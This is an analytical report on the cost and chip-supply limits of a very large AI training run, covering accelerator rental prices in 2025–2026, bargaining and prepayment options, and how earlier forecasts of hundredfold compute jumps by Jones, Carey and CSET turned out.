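Competition among chipmakers can lead to larger discounts. Dylan Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it used any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to switch. They say Nvidia prefers investing in its customers to cutting prices, which would reduce its profit margin and alarm investors. Such an investment lowers the customer's net cost, although the customer gives up shares as part of the exchange.

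A 30% reduction would cut the $137 billion to $96 billion. But the threat to switch to TPUs is weaker for an order this large. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the reference run would need a year's output, even if Broadcom sold every TPU to one developer.

A developer can also pay in advance. AI laboratories have agreed to pay more than 20% of some long rental contracts up front, which SemiAnalysis says was unusual for contracts of four years or more. The effect on the price depends on what the seller does with the money. If a rental company uses it to buy chips that Nvidia would have sold to someone else, the developer moves up the queue and total supply stays the same. If a memory manufacturer uses it to build a production line it wouldn't otherwise have built, e rises.

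Memory makers hesitate to build because they fear new capacity could sit idle once demand falls, an executive at one of them told Reuters. A developer that pays in advance takes over some of this risk. With d = 1, if prepayment raised e from 0 to 0.5, the run's rent would fall from $137 billion to $109 billion. Paying 20% of the original $82 billion two years early would cost about $3.4 billion in interest at 10% a year, so prepaying looks attractive if it adds that much capacity. Because no manufacturer will build a line for 180 days of demand, the developer may also have to promise to keep buying after the run, which could cost more than the interest.

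Nvidia encourages suppliers to invest by committing to buy from them. Huang told Patel that these commitments are enormous, and Patel put them at almost $100 billion. Huang said suppliers invest because they trust Nvidia to resell what they make. A single developer is less able to persuade suppliers to invest unless its other business is growing fast enough to use the chips.

### Turning to TPUs and custom chips

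Non-Nvidia accelerators cost less mainly because their sellers take less profit. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so a competitor can charge much less and still make money. Patel and colleagues valued Anthropic's direct purchase of 400,000 TPUs at about $10 billion, including the finished racks, or $25,000 per TPU. That is roughly $11,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $13,000 to $17,000 for a GB200 system. They also estimated that an outside customer's total hourly cost could be up to 30% lower for a TPU than for a GB200.

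These savings reduce the starting price but not the share s, because the 20 million H100-equivalents in the model already include TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Adding TPUs would lower s if it had been calculated from Nvidia's output alone, but lowering it here would count those chips twice.

Other developers also want the cheaper chips. More than 20% of the TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, according to SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*. Google has also promised to rent many more to Anthropic and Meta. A developer that wanted several million TPUs would have to outbid them, which would shrink the TPUs' price advantage over Nvidia's chips.

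By designing its own chip, a developer could eventually avoid paying the high profit margins of outside suppliers. This helps little with a training run that starts in a year or two, because the developer would still need memory and packaging from the same few manufacturers. Ford and King note that even Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, which have their own chip programmes, depend on access to memory.

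### Spreading the order over time

Buying more slowly is the most dependable way to reduce the price increase. Even if sales stayed at 20 million H100-equivalents every half year, manufacturers would sell 80 million in two years. The reference run would need 10% of them, so the price multiple would be only 1.1, even with d = 1 and no supply response. The rent for the 180 days would be about $91 billion instead of $137 billion.

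A developer that spreads its purchase over time has to find work for the chips that arrive first, since the training run needs all of them at once. This is fairly easy for a company with many paying customers and expensive for one without. When training begins, the developer has to stop using those chips to serve customers, so spreading the purchase also spreads the pressure on the market, but the developer still bears the cost of interrupting its own services.

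Being willing to wait can also strengthen a buyer's bargaining position. *Photons = Tokens* applies a standard result about durable goods to chips. A buyer that loses little by waiting won't pay much more today than it expects to pay later, so a dominant seller has to lower its current price. Buyers had little of this leverage in 2026, because they expected servers to cost more the following year. SemiAnalysis describes rental companies hurrying to buy hardware before the next increase, which raises prices further. Buyers will gain more leverage from waiting if supply catches up.

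### How rivals might respond

Other buyers in the model reduce their purchases as the price rises. Real competitors might try to buy more when they learn about the order, because they fear running out of chips or falling behind a much larger model. Suppose they want 20% more chips than before at every price. With fixed supply and d = 1, the price multiple rises from 1.7 to 2, and the run costs $164 billion. With d = 0.5, the multiple rises from 2.8 to 4, and the run costs about $328 billion.

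The memory market is a partial precedent. In October 2025, OpenAI signed initial deals with Samsung and SK Hynix that would require up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029. Analysts cited by DIGITIMES calculated that this could be as much as 40% of world production of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. The share in the model happens to be the same. That same month, according to Reuters, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told the memory maker Micron that they would take everything it could deliver, whatever the price.

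It isn't clear that OpenAI's deals caused this. Manufacturers' stocks of memory had been falling since late 2024, and prices had already risen a lot. Some analysts thought OpenAI's volume was unrealistic in the near term, so competitors may not have taken it literally. But the requests to Micron show that the richest buyers can be almost indifferent to price for a while, and a developer would have to outbid them for the reference run.

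A developer could try to hide its plans by renting through several cloud companies, and that might work for the first few hundred thousand chips. But an order for eight million would be hard to hide from suppliers, who also sell to its competitors.

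## What recent accelerator shortages show about prices

The shortages since 2020 offer some evidence of the size of the two elasticities that the price model depends on. This evidence is hard to interpret because each price index covers a different part of the market, and two of the indexes moved in opposite directions in early 2026.

### How companies rent accelerators

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by contract length. The shortest contracts, under three months, include on-demand rental and spot rental, which is usually cheaper because the provider can take the chips back. Posted on-demand prices lag because providers change them only when nearly all their chips are in use or too many are idle. In early 2026, Amazon raised its price for a server with eight H200s by 15%, the first major cloud price change in 18 months, according to *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market*, a lender's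 blog post.

Smaller AI companies mostly sign contracts of one to three years. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year price the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because it reflects demand from customers other than the big laboratories and from large buyers who need a little extra capacity.

AI laboratories account for most of the four- to five-year deals. Rental companies like these deals because they can borrow against them to build the data centre. In early 2026 the laboratories were also renewing their old H100 leases and taking shorter ones, which kept chips from returning to the one-year market. The one-year price can therefore rise quickly while most of the world's chips stay under contract at older prices.

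The indices measure different things:

- SemiAnalysis surveys buyers and sellers about one-year H100 contracts. It also publishes a composite index, an hourly average of cloud prices in which the largest clouds count most.
- Ornn, a company that also brokers chip rentals, uses only completed spot transactions, as Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, explains.
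- Silicon Data (2025) tracks on-demand rates and adjusts them for location, cluster size and the connections between chips.
- Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* reports privately negotiated deals.

In April 2026 these sources gave very different prices for the same chip:

| Measure | B200 price per hour, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis composite index | $3.68 |
| Compute Desk, private deals | $3.82 |
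| Ornn, spot transactions | $4.95 |
| Compute Desk, listed rates | $5.24 |

As late as July, CF Benchmarks (2026) wrote that no single transparent reference price for renting H100s was widely established. CF Benchmarks is trying to provide one with its own index, and S&P Global Energy with the daily price assessments it has since launched.

### From the 2020–21 shortage to the low of October 2025

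In 2020 and 2021, gamers and cryptocurrency miners wanted more graphics cards than Nvidia and AMD could supply. Many cards resold for around twice their list price or more, while list prices changed much less. Resale prices fell back in 2022 as mining collapsed. These were mostly consumer cards, which people bought one at a time, so the episode is weak evidence about contracts for thousands of accelerators.

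The H100 shortage of 2023 is more relevant, and SemiAnalysis's price history covers it. The contract column gives the range of the middle half of the prices SemiAnalysis surveyed.

| Period | One-year H100 contract | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | no data |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
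| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | no data |

The shortage peaked in late 2023, when start-ups were calling anyone who might help them get GPUs, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*. Contract prices alone would not have shown this, because the price of a one-year contract was slightly lower in that half-year than in the one before. A company that could get a contract paid about $3 an hour, while others had to wait or pay closer to the composite price of $6.62.

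Sequoia found that most companies could get GPUs fairly easily by mid-2024. The midpoint of the one-year range fell 44% from early 2023 to October 2025, when it reached $1.70. Demand for AI grew quickly throughout, but supply grew faster, and more than 300 providers had entered the market by the end of 2025, according to *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025). Crosley puts the total fall at 64%, from a peak of $8 in late 2024. But SemiAnalysis' composite index was already below $4 by then, so the $8 may be an older price or a large cloud company's list price.

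### The rise in 2026

By March 2026 the midpoint of the one-year contract price range had risen 38%, to $2.35. Nearly all of the increase came in February and March, and it only brought the price back to its spring 2024 level. The composite index, which gives more weight to large clouds, didn't rise.

Chinese reporting gives a smaller rise. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* cites a Chinese outlet whose sources thought 40% was too high. The same article has rents rising from 50,000–60,000 yuan to 80,000–90,000, or about 55%, but the later figure includes rack costs and the earlier one may not. China is also a separate market, because US export controls restrict what its companies can buy. The 20–30% figure casts doubt on the precision of SemiAnalysis' estimate, but the SemiAnalysis survey is still the better evidence for buyers outside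 China.

By contrast, Ornn's spot prices for renting H100s and B200s fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter and recovered from April, according to the iXBT article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). SemiAnalysis was reporting at the time that on-demand chips had sold out. Perhaps Ornn's transactions came from a small group of providers that still had chips to rent.

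*GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) reported that the B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March, near the lowest point of this dip, to $4.95 in late April. If $2.31 was 23% below the January price, the B200 cost about $3 an hour in January, and the increase since January was about 65%. Tunguz is an investor, and his numbers come from Ornn's index, so they aren't independent evidence.

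The indices disagreed again in late May. Ornn's H100 price jumped to about $3.20 and then fell to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gently to $2.64, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide that favours Silicon Data. Anyone who measured the price increase on Ornn's peak day would have got a much larger number.

From January to late October, rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Ornn data in an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported by Asianet Newsable. iXBT cites the same analysis but gives increases of 54%, 111% and 143%. Its figures for all chips range from 9% to 143%, the same range that Asianet Newsable gives for how far rents stood above a steadily depreciating price. iXBT probably mistook that comparison for the increase since January.

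The older H100 had a larger percentage increase than the B200 on Silicon Data's index, but a smaller one on Ornn's. Silicon Data's H100 rental price rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in early August, while its B200 price rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*.

Posted prices followed in the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives the new on-demand rates that Nebius, a large rental company, charged from 1 October:

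| Chip | Old rate | New rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

H100 transaction prices were still rising in mid-October, when they were 4.6% higher than a month earlier, according to EconoTimes. By late November, the implied H100 price was $2.95.

The implied B200 price of $9.52 for the same date looks too high for a large customer, since it exceeds even Nebius' new on-demand rate. Applying Ornn's 120% increase to a January price of $3 gives a B200 price of about $6.60 in October. At that price, the B200 version of the reference run would cost about $101 billion, compared with $145 billion at the November price.

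### How the shortage spread to memory and servers

Memory prices rose much more than H100 rents. SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reported that the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 45–50% in the fourth quarter of 2025. TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) then raised the forecast for the following quarter from 55–60% to 90–95%. If both forecasts were right, prices nearly tripled in six months. SemiAnalysis later estimated that prices had risen sixfold in a year.

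The rise then slowed. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast an increase of 13% to 18% for the third quarter of 2026, partly because makers of phones and computers could no longer afford higher prices. Several American cloud companies had also signed multi-year agreements that limit how much suppliers can charge them, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). A developer without such an agreement would have to compete for the remaining memory.

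When memory became more expensive, server makers raised their prices by considerably more than their costs had gone up. Rental companies had planned their new sites around the old prices, and SemiAnalysis reports that some delayed or abandoned projects because they expected a lower return. That kept chips off the rental market just as demand was increasing, and rents rose further.

Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives a median asking price of $544,280 for a server with eight B300s, or $68,035 per chip. At the $4.03 an hour that Compute Desk found in private deals in April, a rental company would have to rent out a chip for about 23 months without a break to recover that price, before paying for power, buildings or interest. Each 10% increase in the server price adds more than two months. A company that expects rents to fall when the next generation of chips arrives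 may reasonably decide to wait before buying.

Higher rents normally encourage suppliers to add capacity. In early 2026 the shortage that raised rents also made new capacity more expensive, so for a few months suppliers may have added almost no extra capacity in response. An order for the reference run could delay other companies' data centres in the same way.

Existing machines gained value too. According to a Chinese source cited by TrendForce, an H200 system bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million yuan after more than a year of use.

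China also shows how much prices can rise when buyers can't get more chips legally. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a B300 system that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million there. That is about 4.7 times as much, although some of the difference pays smugglers for their risk.

### Which elasticities fit the 2026 rise

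Dividing a change in rental capacity by the change in price does not reliably measure how the supply of chips responds to price. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) reports that from March to September 2026, the A100 capacity that providers listed for on-demand rental rose 13% and the spot price rose 20%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a supply elasticity of about 0.7. But the A100 dates from 2020, so hardly any of the added chips can have been new. Providers probably moved them from expired contracts into the on-demand market.

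The same data would give a nonsensical estimate of the elasticity of demand. The share of listed A100s in use rose from 74% to 90%, and customers rented about 37% more of them at a higher price. They did so because their demand had grown, and the elasticity depends on how much they would have rented if the price hadn't changed.

The same unknown affects any estimate from the H100's rise. Suppose that buyers would have wanted G times as many chips in March 2026 as in October 2025 if the price had stayed the same. They actually got Q times as many, and the price rose by a factor of x. The elasticity of demand is then

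> d = ln(G ÷ Q) ÷ ln(x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. SemiAnalysis' survey gives x = 1.38. If the supply of chips grew at Epoch AI's rate of 2.6 times a year, Q was about 1.49 over the five months. Nobody has measured G, so the table tries four values. The price multiple is for a run that takes 40% of a fixed supply.

| Growth in demand at the old price (G) | d if the price rose 38% | Price multiple for the run | d if the price rose 25% |
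|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 0.2 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 1.75 times | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 times | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

All four values of G seem possible. Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in the first quarter of 2026, but other companies grew more slowly, and revenue can grow without a proportional increase in chips. The rent for the reference run would range from about $113 billion to more than $800 billion, depending on G.

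The estimate depends just as much on the assumption about supply. If the laboratories kept all the additional chips and the one-year market got none, Q was 1, and demand growth of 1.6 times would imply an elasticity of 1.5 instead of 0.2. However, the on-demand market was sold out, and customers who found nothing to rent would have paid more. The price that would have balanced supply and demand was therefore probably higher than $2.35, and the true elasticity was probably lower than the estimate in the table.

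The episode also differs from the reference run because thousands of buyers increased their orders over several months in 2026, while total supply was growing. The run would be one order for a large share of the market, with a deadline. Spot prices are an especially poor guide to such an order, because few deals set them and buyers and sellers can't see what others paid. Compute Desk found that which chip was more expensive, the B300 or the B200, changed four times in two months.

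The 2026 rise is therefore consistent with the earlier judgement that an urgent order would raise prices 1.7 to 2.8 times, but also with much smaller and much larger increases. Prices can rise even when supply is growing. One-year H100 rents rose by more than a third while the world's stock of AI chips was probably growing by about half.

### Could a glut make the run cheaper?

Prices could also fall again, as they did from 2023 to 2025. In mid-2024 Sequoia argued that renting out GPUs was becoming a commodity business, in which new providers kept entering and none had much control over prices, and that each new generation of chips would reduce the value of the last. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's chief executive joked in March 2025 that nobody would take chips of the H100's generation even as a gift once Blackwell chips shipped in volume.

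The argument predicted the fall to $1.70 fairly well, but not the rise that followed. In *H100 prices are melting UP*, Latent Space acknowledges that the decline it described in October 2024 didn't last. The mechanism behind that decline still exists, though. With Rubin chips on the way, FutureSearch's *January 2027* expects the substitution of newer chips to be the main force pulling H200 rents down.

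Ornn's estimates of long-term prices also suggest that people close to the market don't expect the 2026 prices to last. A five-year H200 contract costs 44% as much per hour as a one-month contract, and the prices imply that the fourth and fifth years are worth about a third of today's one-month rate. However, Ornn's analysts produce these estimates, and nobody has to trade at them. Some of the gap may also be an ordinary discount for a long commitment.

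Sceptics already see signs of excess capacity. According to ARPU, Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, argues that companies such as Meta and SpaceX wouldn't be renting servers to their rivals if they needed the servers themselves. Two investors said in Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* that they had turned down companies building markets for compute because the shortage might be temporary. But spare capacity at one company is weak evidence of a general glut when others are paying rising prices for capacity. A shortage of memory also makes a glut in 2027 less likely. In its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), TrendForce expected the gap between memory supply and demand to widen that year, despite new factories at all three large manufacturers.

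If H100 rents returned to $1.70, the reference run would cost about $60 billion before counting its own effect on the price, and about $100 billion if it pushed the price up by a factor of 1.7. How much lower rents would help a developer depends on why they fell. If new factories and better chips bring prices down, a developer with healthy revenue gets a cheaper run. If prices fall because customers want less AI than the industry expected, the developer's own sales would probably fall too, and lenders would be less willing to finance accelerators that were losing resale value.

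## How earlier forecasts of a hundredfold jump turned out

Notable forecasts in 2018, 2020 and 2022 compared the cost of much larger training runs with budgets and chip supply. Enough time has passed to see how well this method worked. The 2020 forecast is the closest to the reference run because it concerned a single hundredfold jump.

### Jones's forecast after GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Two months later, Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, on a timescale of months. He used "overhang" to mean a period when people can already build a far more capable system but haven't realised it.

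He compared the cost of a larger model with what big technology companies were already spending. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital projects, which he rounded to $100 billion in total. A hundred times GPT-3's compute bill would be $500 million, and he thought even $1 billion or more was entirely plausible. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology he considered further from market.

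The $5 million estimate was based on V100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that cost about $10,000 each and ran at 30 trillion operations per second. That works out to roughly $1,000 per petaFLOPS-day (8.64e19 FLOP). Consumer graphics cards could in theory cut this to $25, though Jones doubted anyone would get that low. The later price fell between the two. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours. At $2.35 an hour, that would cost about $72 million, or roughly $165 per petaFLOPS-day.

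Jones also considered whether competition might deter companies from spending $1 billion. If many of them built similar models, none could charge much, so each would expect little profit. He didn't think this would matter while there were so many human-run systems left to replace.

### Was GPT-3 really 1% of Nvidia's sales?

Jones estimated that 500 V100s could train GPT-3 in a year. They would cost $5 million, or about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. He warned that several projects attempting a hundredfold increase could use up the supply of chips, which manufacturers would struggle to expand within months.

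The real share was less than half of that. Nvidia (2020) reported data-centre revenue of $1.14 billion for the quarter that ended in April, so GPT-3's $5 million of chips made up 0.44% of it. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's data center sales top gaming for the first time* (2020) reported that this revenue rose to $1.75 billion in the next quarter, but part of the increase came from Mellanox, a networking company that Nvidia had just bought. Nvidia said Mellanox contributed 14% of company revenue, or about $540 million. If all of that counted as data-centre revenue, the rest was $1.21 billion and GPT-3's chips were 0.41% of it.

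If GPT-3 took 1% of a quarter's sales, a project a hundred times larger would have needed the whole quarter's sales. At the corrected share of 0.44%, it would have needed 44%. Two such projects would still have taken most of a quarter's output, so Jones's warning holds. His chip count also looks a little high. At 30 trillion operations per second per chip, GPT-3's 3.14e23 FLOP would take about 330 chips running for a year, which lowers the share to 0.29%.

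### When the hundredfold run arrived

Nine months after the post, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed and called his own post "shrill". He still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold increase within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase was very unlikely in that time.

He still believed that companies could afford vastly larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the money had turned out to be much harder than he expected. He had assumed that others would react to GPT-3 roughly as he had, yet he knew of no one else who had dropped everything to move into AI safety because of it.

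In the comments on the original post, the essayist Gwern had argued that Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had no reason to place so large a bet because they didn't share OpenAI's belief that simple models would keep improving with scale. Two years later he thought both had moved a long way towards OpenAI's view. Even then, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he expected only that $10 million training runs would become increasingly ordinary, a small fraction of what Jones had in mind.

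In a later note on that essay, Gwern wrote that ChatGPT's launch had panicked the large companies. He was writing about their willingness to release products, but he also said the panic led Google to merge its laboratories and concentrate on a competing model. A popular product probably did more to increase budgets than GPT-3's published results had. But OpenAI must have committed the money for GPT-4 before ChatGPT's launch, because GPT-4 came out less than four months after it.

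GPT-4 was released in March 2023, just under three years after GPT-3, and used about 67 times as much compute, based on the estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP. The first training run to exceed 100 times GPT-3's compute was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, which Epoch AI has put at around 5e25 FLOP with low confidence. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is better documented, and Meta's figure of 3.8e25 FLOP is about 121 times GPT-3's compute. Jones's hundredfold jump therefore took between three and a half and four years, and it happened through intermediate models rather than in a single step.

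### Carey's limit on private spending

Two years before Jones, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that budgets would limit the growth of compute. OpenAI had just reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Computing was getting cheaper, but only by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

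The time left before spending hits a ceiling is then

> years left = years per tenfold rise in cost × log₁₀(ceiling ÷ current cost)

Carey put the cost of the largest experiment, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, at about $10 million. He set the ceiling for a private company at $20 billion, roughly the research budget of Amazon or Google. That is 2,000 times as much, so the trend could last about 3.7 to 4.6 years, until 2022 or early 2023. A government willing to spend 1% of US GDP, as on the Manhattan Project, could spend $200 billion and sustain the trend for five to six years.

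He stressed that these were upper bounds and that the trend might end sooner, which it did. Even the full purchase price of GPT-4's hardware, about $800 million, was 4% of his ceiling for private spending. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for five years. Starting from AlphaGo Zero's 1.6e23 FLOP, it would have led to a training run of about 2.3e28 FLOP by mid-2023, roughly 1,100 times GPT-4's compute, and to the reference run before the end of 2023.

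Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs had already stalled when Carey wrote. GPT-3 (2020) used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero (2017).

Carey's ceiling of $20 billion on what a company could spend has proved too low. It is about a tenth of the average capital budget of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2026. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, adopted his argument and added that companies would be reluctant to take money from other research. It acknowledged in a footnote that they might raise their total budgets instead, which they did. A commenter on the post correctly objected that chipmakers would build more factories if somebody wanted a huge number of processors.

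### CSET's model that would cost more than US GDP

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published the most detailed of these forecasts in January 2022. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended the trend from OpenAI's 2018 analysis, with its doubling time of 3.4 months, and priced it at Google's cloud rates of about $450 per petaFLOPS-day. On that line the largest model would already have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. At constant prices, it would then have passed several famous projects:

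| Comparison | Cost | Date the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of GDP | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | over $20 trillion | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would hardly delay the last date. It would move to November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

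Lohn and Musser used the GDP figure to show that the trend couldn't last, so quoting it as a failed prediction is a misreading. They expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest, and suspected that it already had. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, compared with about 20,000 on the trend line. Staying on the line would have cost only $9.4 million at their prices, so the trend broke long before it reached any of the limits they calculated, and neither money nor chips can explain the shortfall.

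They also estimated the cost of a single hundredfold step, and were fairly accurate. They calculated that a model with 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days of compute, or 3.9e25 FLOP. They expected training to take 7,600 GPUs for a year and cost about $200 million. Llama 3.1 405B used almost exactly the predicted amount of compute, although it has far fewer parameters, and at $2.35 per GPU-hour its training would cost about a third as much.

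### The count of 35 million accelerators

Lohn and Musser's second test was of chip supply. They estimated that about 35 million accelerators reached data centres each year and assumed that each lasted three years. By the end of 2025, training one model on the trend line would have needed all the accelerators in data centres for three years. The training would have taken about 1.6e30 FLOP, more than 3,000 times what Grok 4 used.

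The 35 million is calculated from market shares. The industry shipped 123 million GPUs of all kinds in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia's 15% share implies about 75 million a year. Data centres brought in 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assumed that 37% of its chips, or 28 million, went to data centres. Nvidia reportedly had 80% of the market for AI processors in data centres, which implies a total of 35 million.

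The weak step is using a revenue share to count chips. A data-centre GPU costs many times more than one for a home computer, so 37% of the revenue comes from a much smaller fraction of the units. Lohn and Musser acknowledge in a footnote that this probably makes their count too high, but don't estimate by how much.

Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of how many data-centre chips it sold. The 37% comes from CSET's reading of a June 2020 article, and it matches Nvidia's results that spring. Data-centre revenue was $1.75 billion a quarter, or $7 billion a year, which is $250 per chip if Nvidia sold 28 million. At $10,000 per chip, the same revenue would mean 700,000 chips, a fortieth as many. Sales had grown by 2021, and some data-centre chips cost much less than a V100, so the true number was probably higher than 700,000, but it can't have been anywhere near 28 million.

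A fortyfold error hardly changes the date at which the trend hits the limit. It equals a little over five doublings, so at 3.4 months per doubling, the trend hits the limit about 18 months earlier, in mid-2024. Lohn and Musser make the same point about errors in their count.

The error matters much more when comparing a single order with annual supply. They calculated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year, which they called 0.2% of annual supply. If the supply were 700,000 chips, the order would take 12% of it, enough to affect prices. A forecaster who accepted the figure of 35 million would have concluded that chip supply would not limit any model a company might plausibly want to train.

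### The same supply check in 2026

Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That is 94 times the figure for the spring of 2020.

Jones assumed a one-year run, so for a fair comparison the reference run must also last a year, which halves the number of chips it needs. On GB200s, the chips would then cost $53 billion to $67 billion instead of $107 billion to $137 billion. The last column uses Astra, today's counterpart to GPT-3, as the baseline.

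| | 100 × GPT-3, 2020 | Reference run, 2026 | 100 × Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for a one-year run | $0.5 billion | $53–67 billion | $106–135 billion |
| Share of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales | 44% | 49–63% | 98–125% |
| Share of yearly capital spending by Amazon, Google and Microsoft | 0.8% | 9–12% | 18–23% |

Chip supply has nearly kept up. The reference run would take a slightly larger share of Nvidia's sales than Jones's hundredfold project would have, or about twice the share if GPT-3 needed 330 chips instead of 500. Over the planned 180 days, the run would need chips worth 100% to 127% of a quarter's sales. Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes networking equipment, so the run's share of chip sales alone would be higher.

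Budgets have fallen much further behind. Capital spending by the three companies rose about tenfold, from roughly $60 billion to $585 billion, while the price of the chips needed for a hundredfold jump in compute rose more than a hundredfold. In 2020 any of the three could have paid for such a jump with a negligible share of its planned spending, but now it would be a major expense even for all three combined.

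Nvidia also had more slack in 2020. Data centres brought in 37% of its revenue, so it could have tried to move production from gaming chips to a very large customer. They now bring in 93%, so Nvidia has little other production to divert. Extra supply has to come from growth, and Nvidia's latest figures are encouraging. Its new Rubin systems brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of production shipments. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives a revenue forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, with the latest increase mostly in multi-year memory contracts. Those contracts should support more output, but they leave less memory for a developer seeking alternatives to Nvidia.

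### Which mistakes could happen again

The largest source of error in the older forecasts was the growth rate. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that by 2024 training compute had grown 350 million times in 13 years. That is a doubling every 5.5 months. Between January 2022 and June 2026, doubling at that rate gives growth of about 800 times, while doubling every 3.4 months gives about 49,000 times. Growth has been slower still in the recent past, with compute doubling about every six and a half months between GPT-3 and Astra. A guess that supply will keep growing 2.5 times a year is also sensitive to the assumed rate. If supply only doubled each year, output after two years would be 36% lower.

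Forecasters can also read too much into a slowdown. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* correctly observed that compute was growing more slowly than in the 2010s, but it also suggested that demand for the largest models was weakening, which is hard to believe given the spending of the past few years.

Estimates of chip counts are now much more accurate. Epoch AI's sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5, which is far less than a fortyfold error. That would put the reference run's share of half a year's output anywhere from 27% to 61%, instead of 41%.

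The older forecasts ignored the effect of a large order on prices. Lohn and Musser noted that shortages were already pushing GPUs to two or three times their retail price, and Jones saw that several projects could exhaust supply, but neither worked out what the buyer would then have to pay. The omission mattered little for the runs that developers actually trained, because compute became cheaper and the runs grew in steps while chipmakers expanded. A developer that wanted the reference run within months would have neither advantage.

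Willingness to pay remains the hardest part to forecast. In 2020 a hundredfold run would have cost three of the world's richest companies under 1% of their capital spending, yet it took more than three years to appear. Being able to afford a run is therefore weak evidence that it will happen soon. Carey made the opposite mistake by treating 2018 budgets as a lasting limit. Developers are far more convinced of the value of scale than they were in 2020, but the reference run would still need investors who believe that this particular model is worth tens of billions of dollars more than a smaller one.

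## What the limits mean for scaling-law extrapolation

Forecasters often extend a scaling law to larger amounts of training compute to guess how good future models will be. The law relates a model's error to the compute used to train it, but doesn't account for whether a developer can afford that compute or get the chips. Budgets and chip supply therefore limit how far a forecaster can reasonably extrapolate for a given date.

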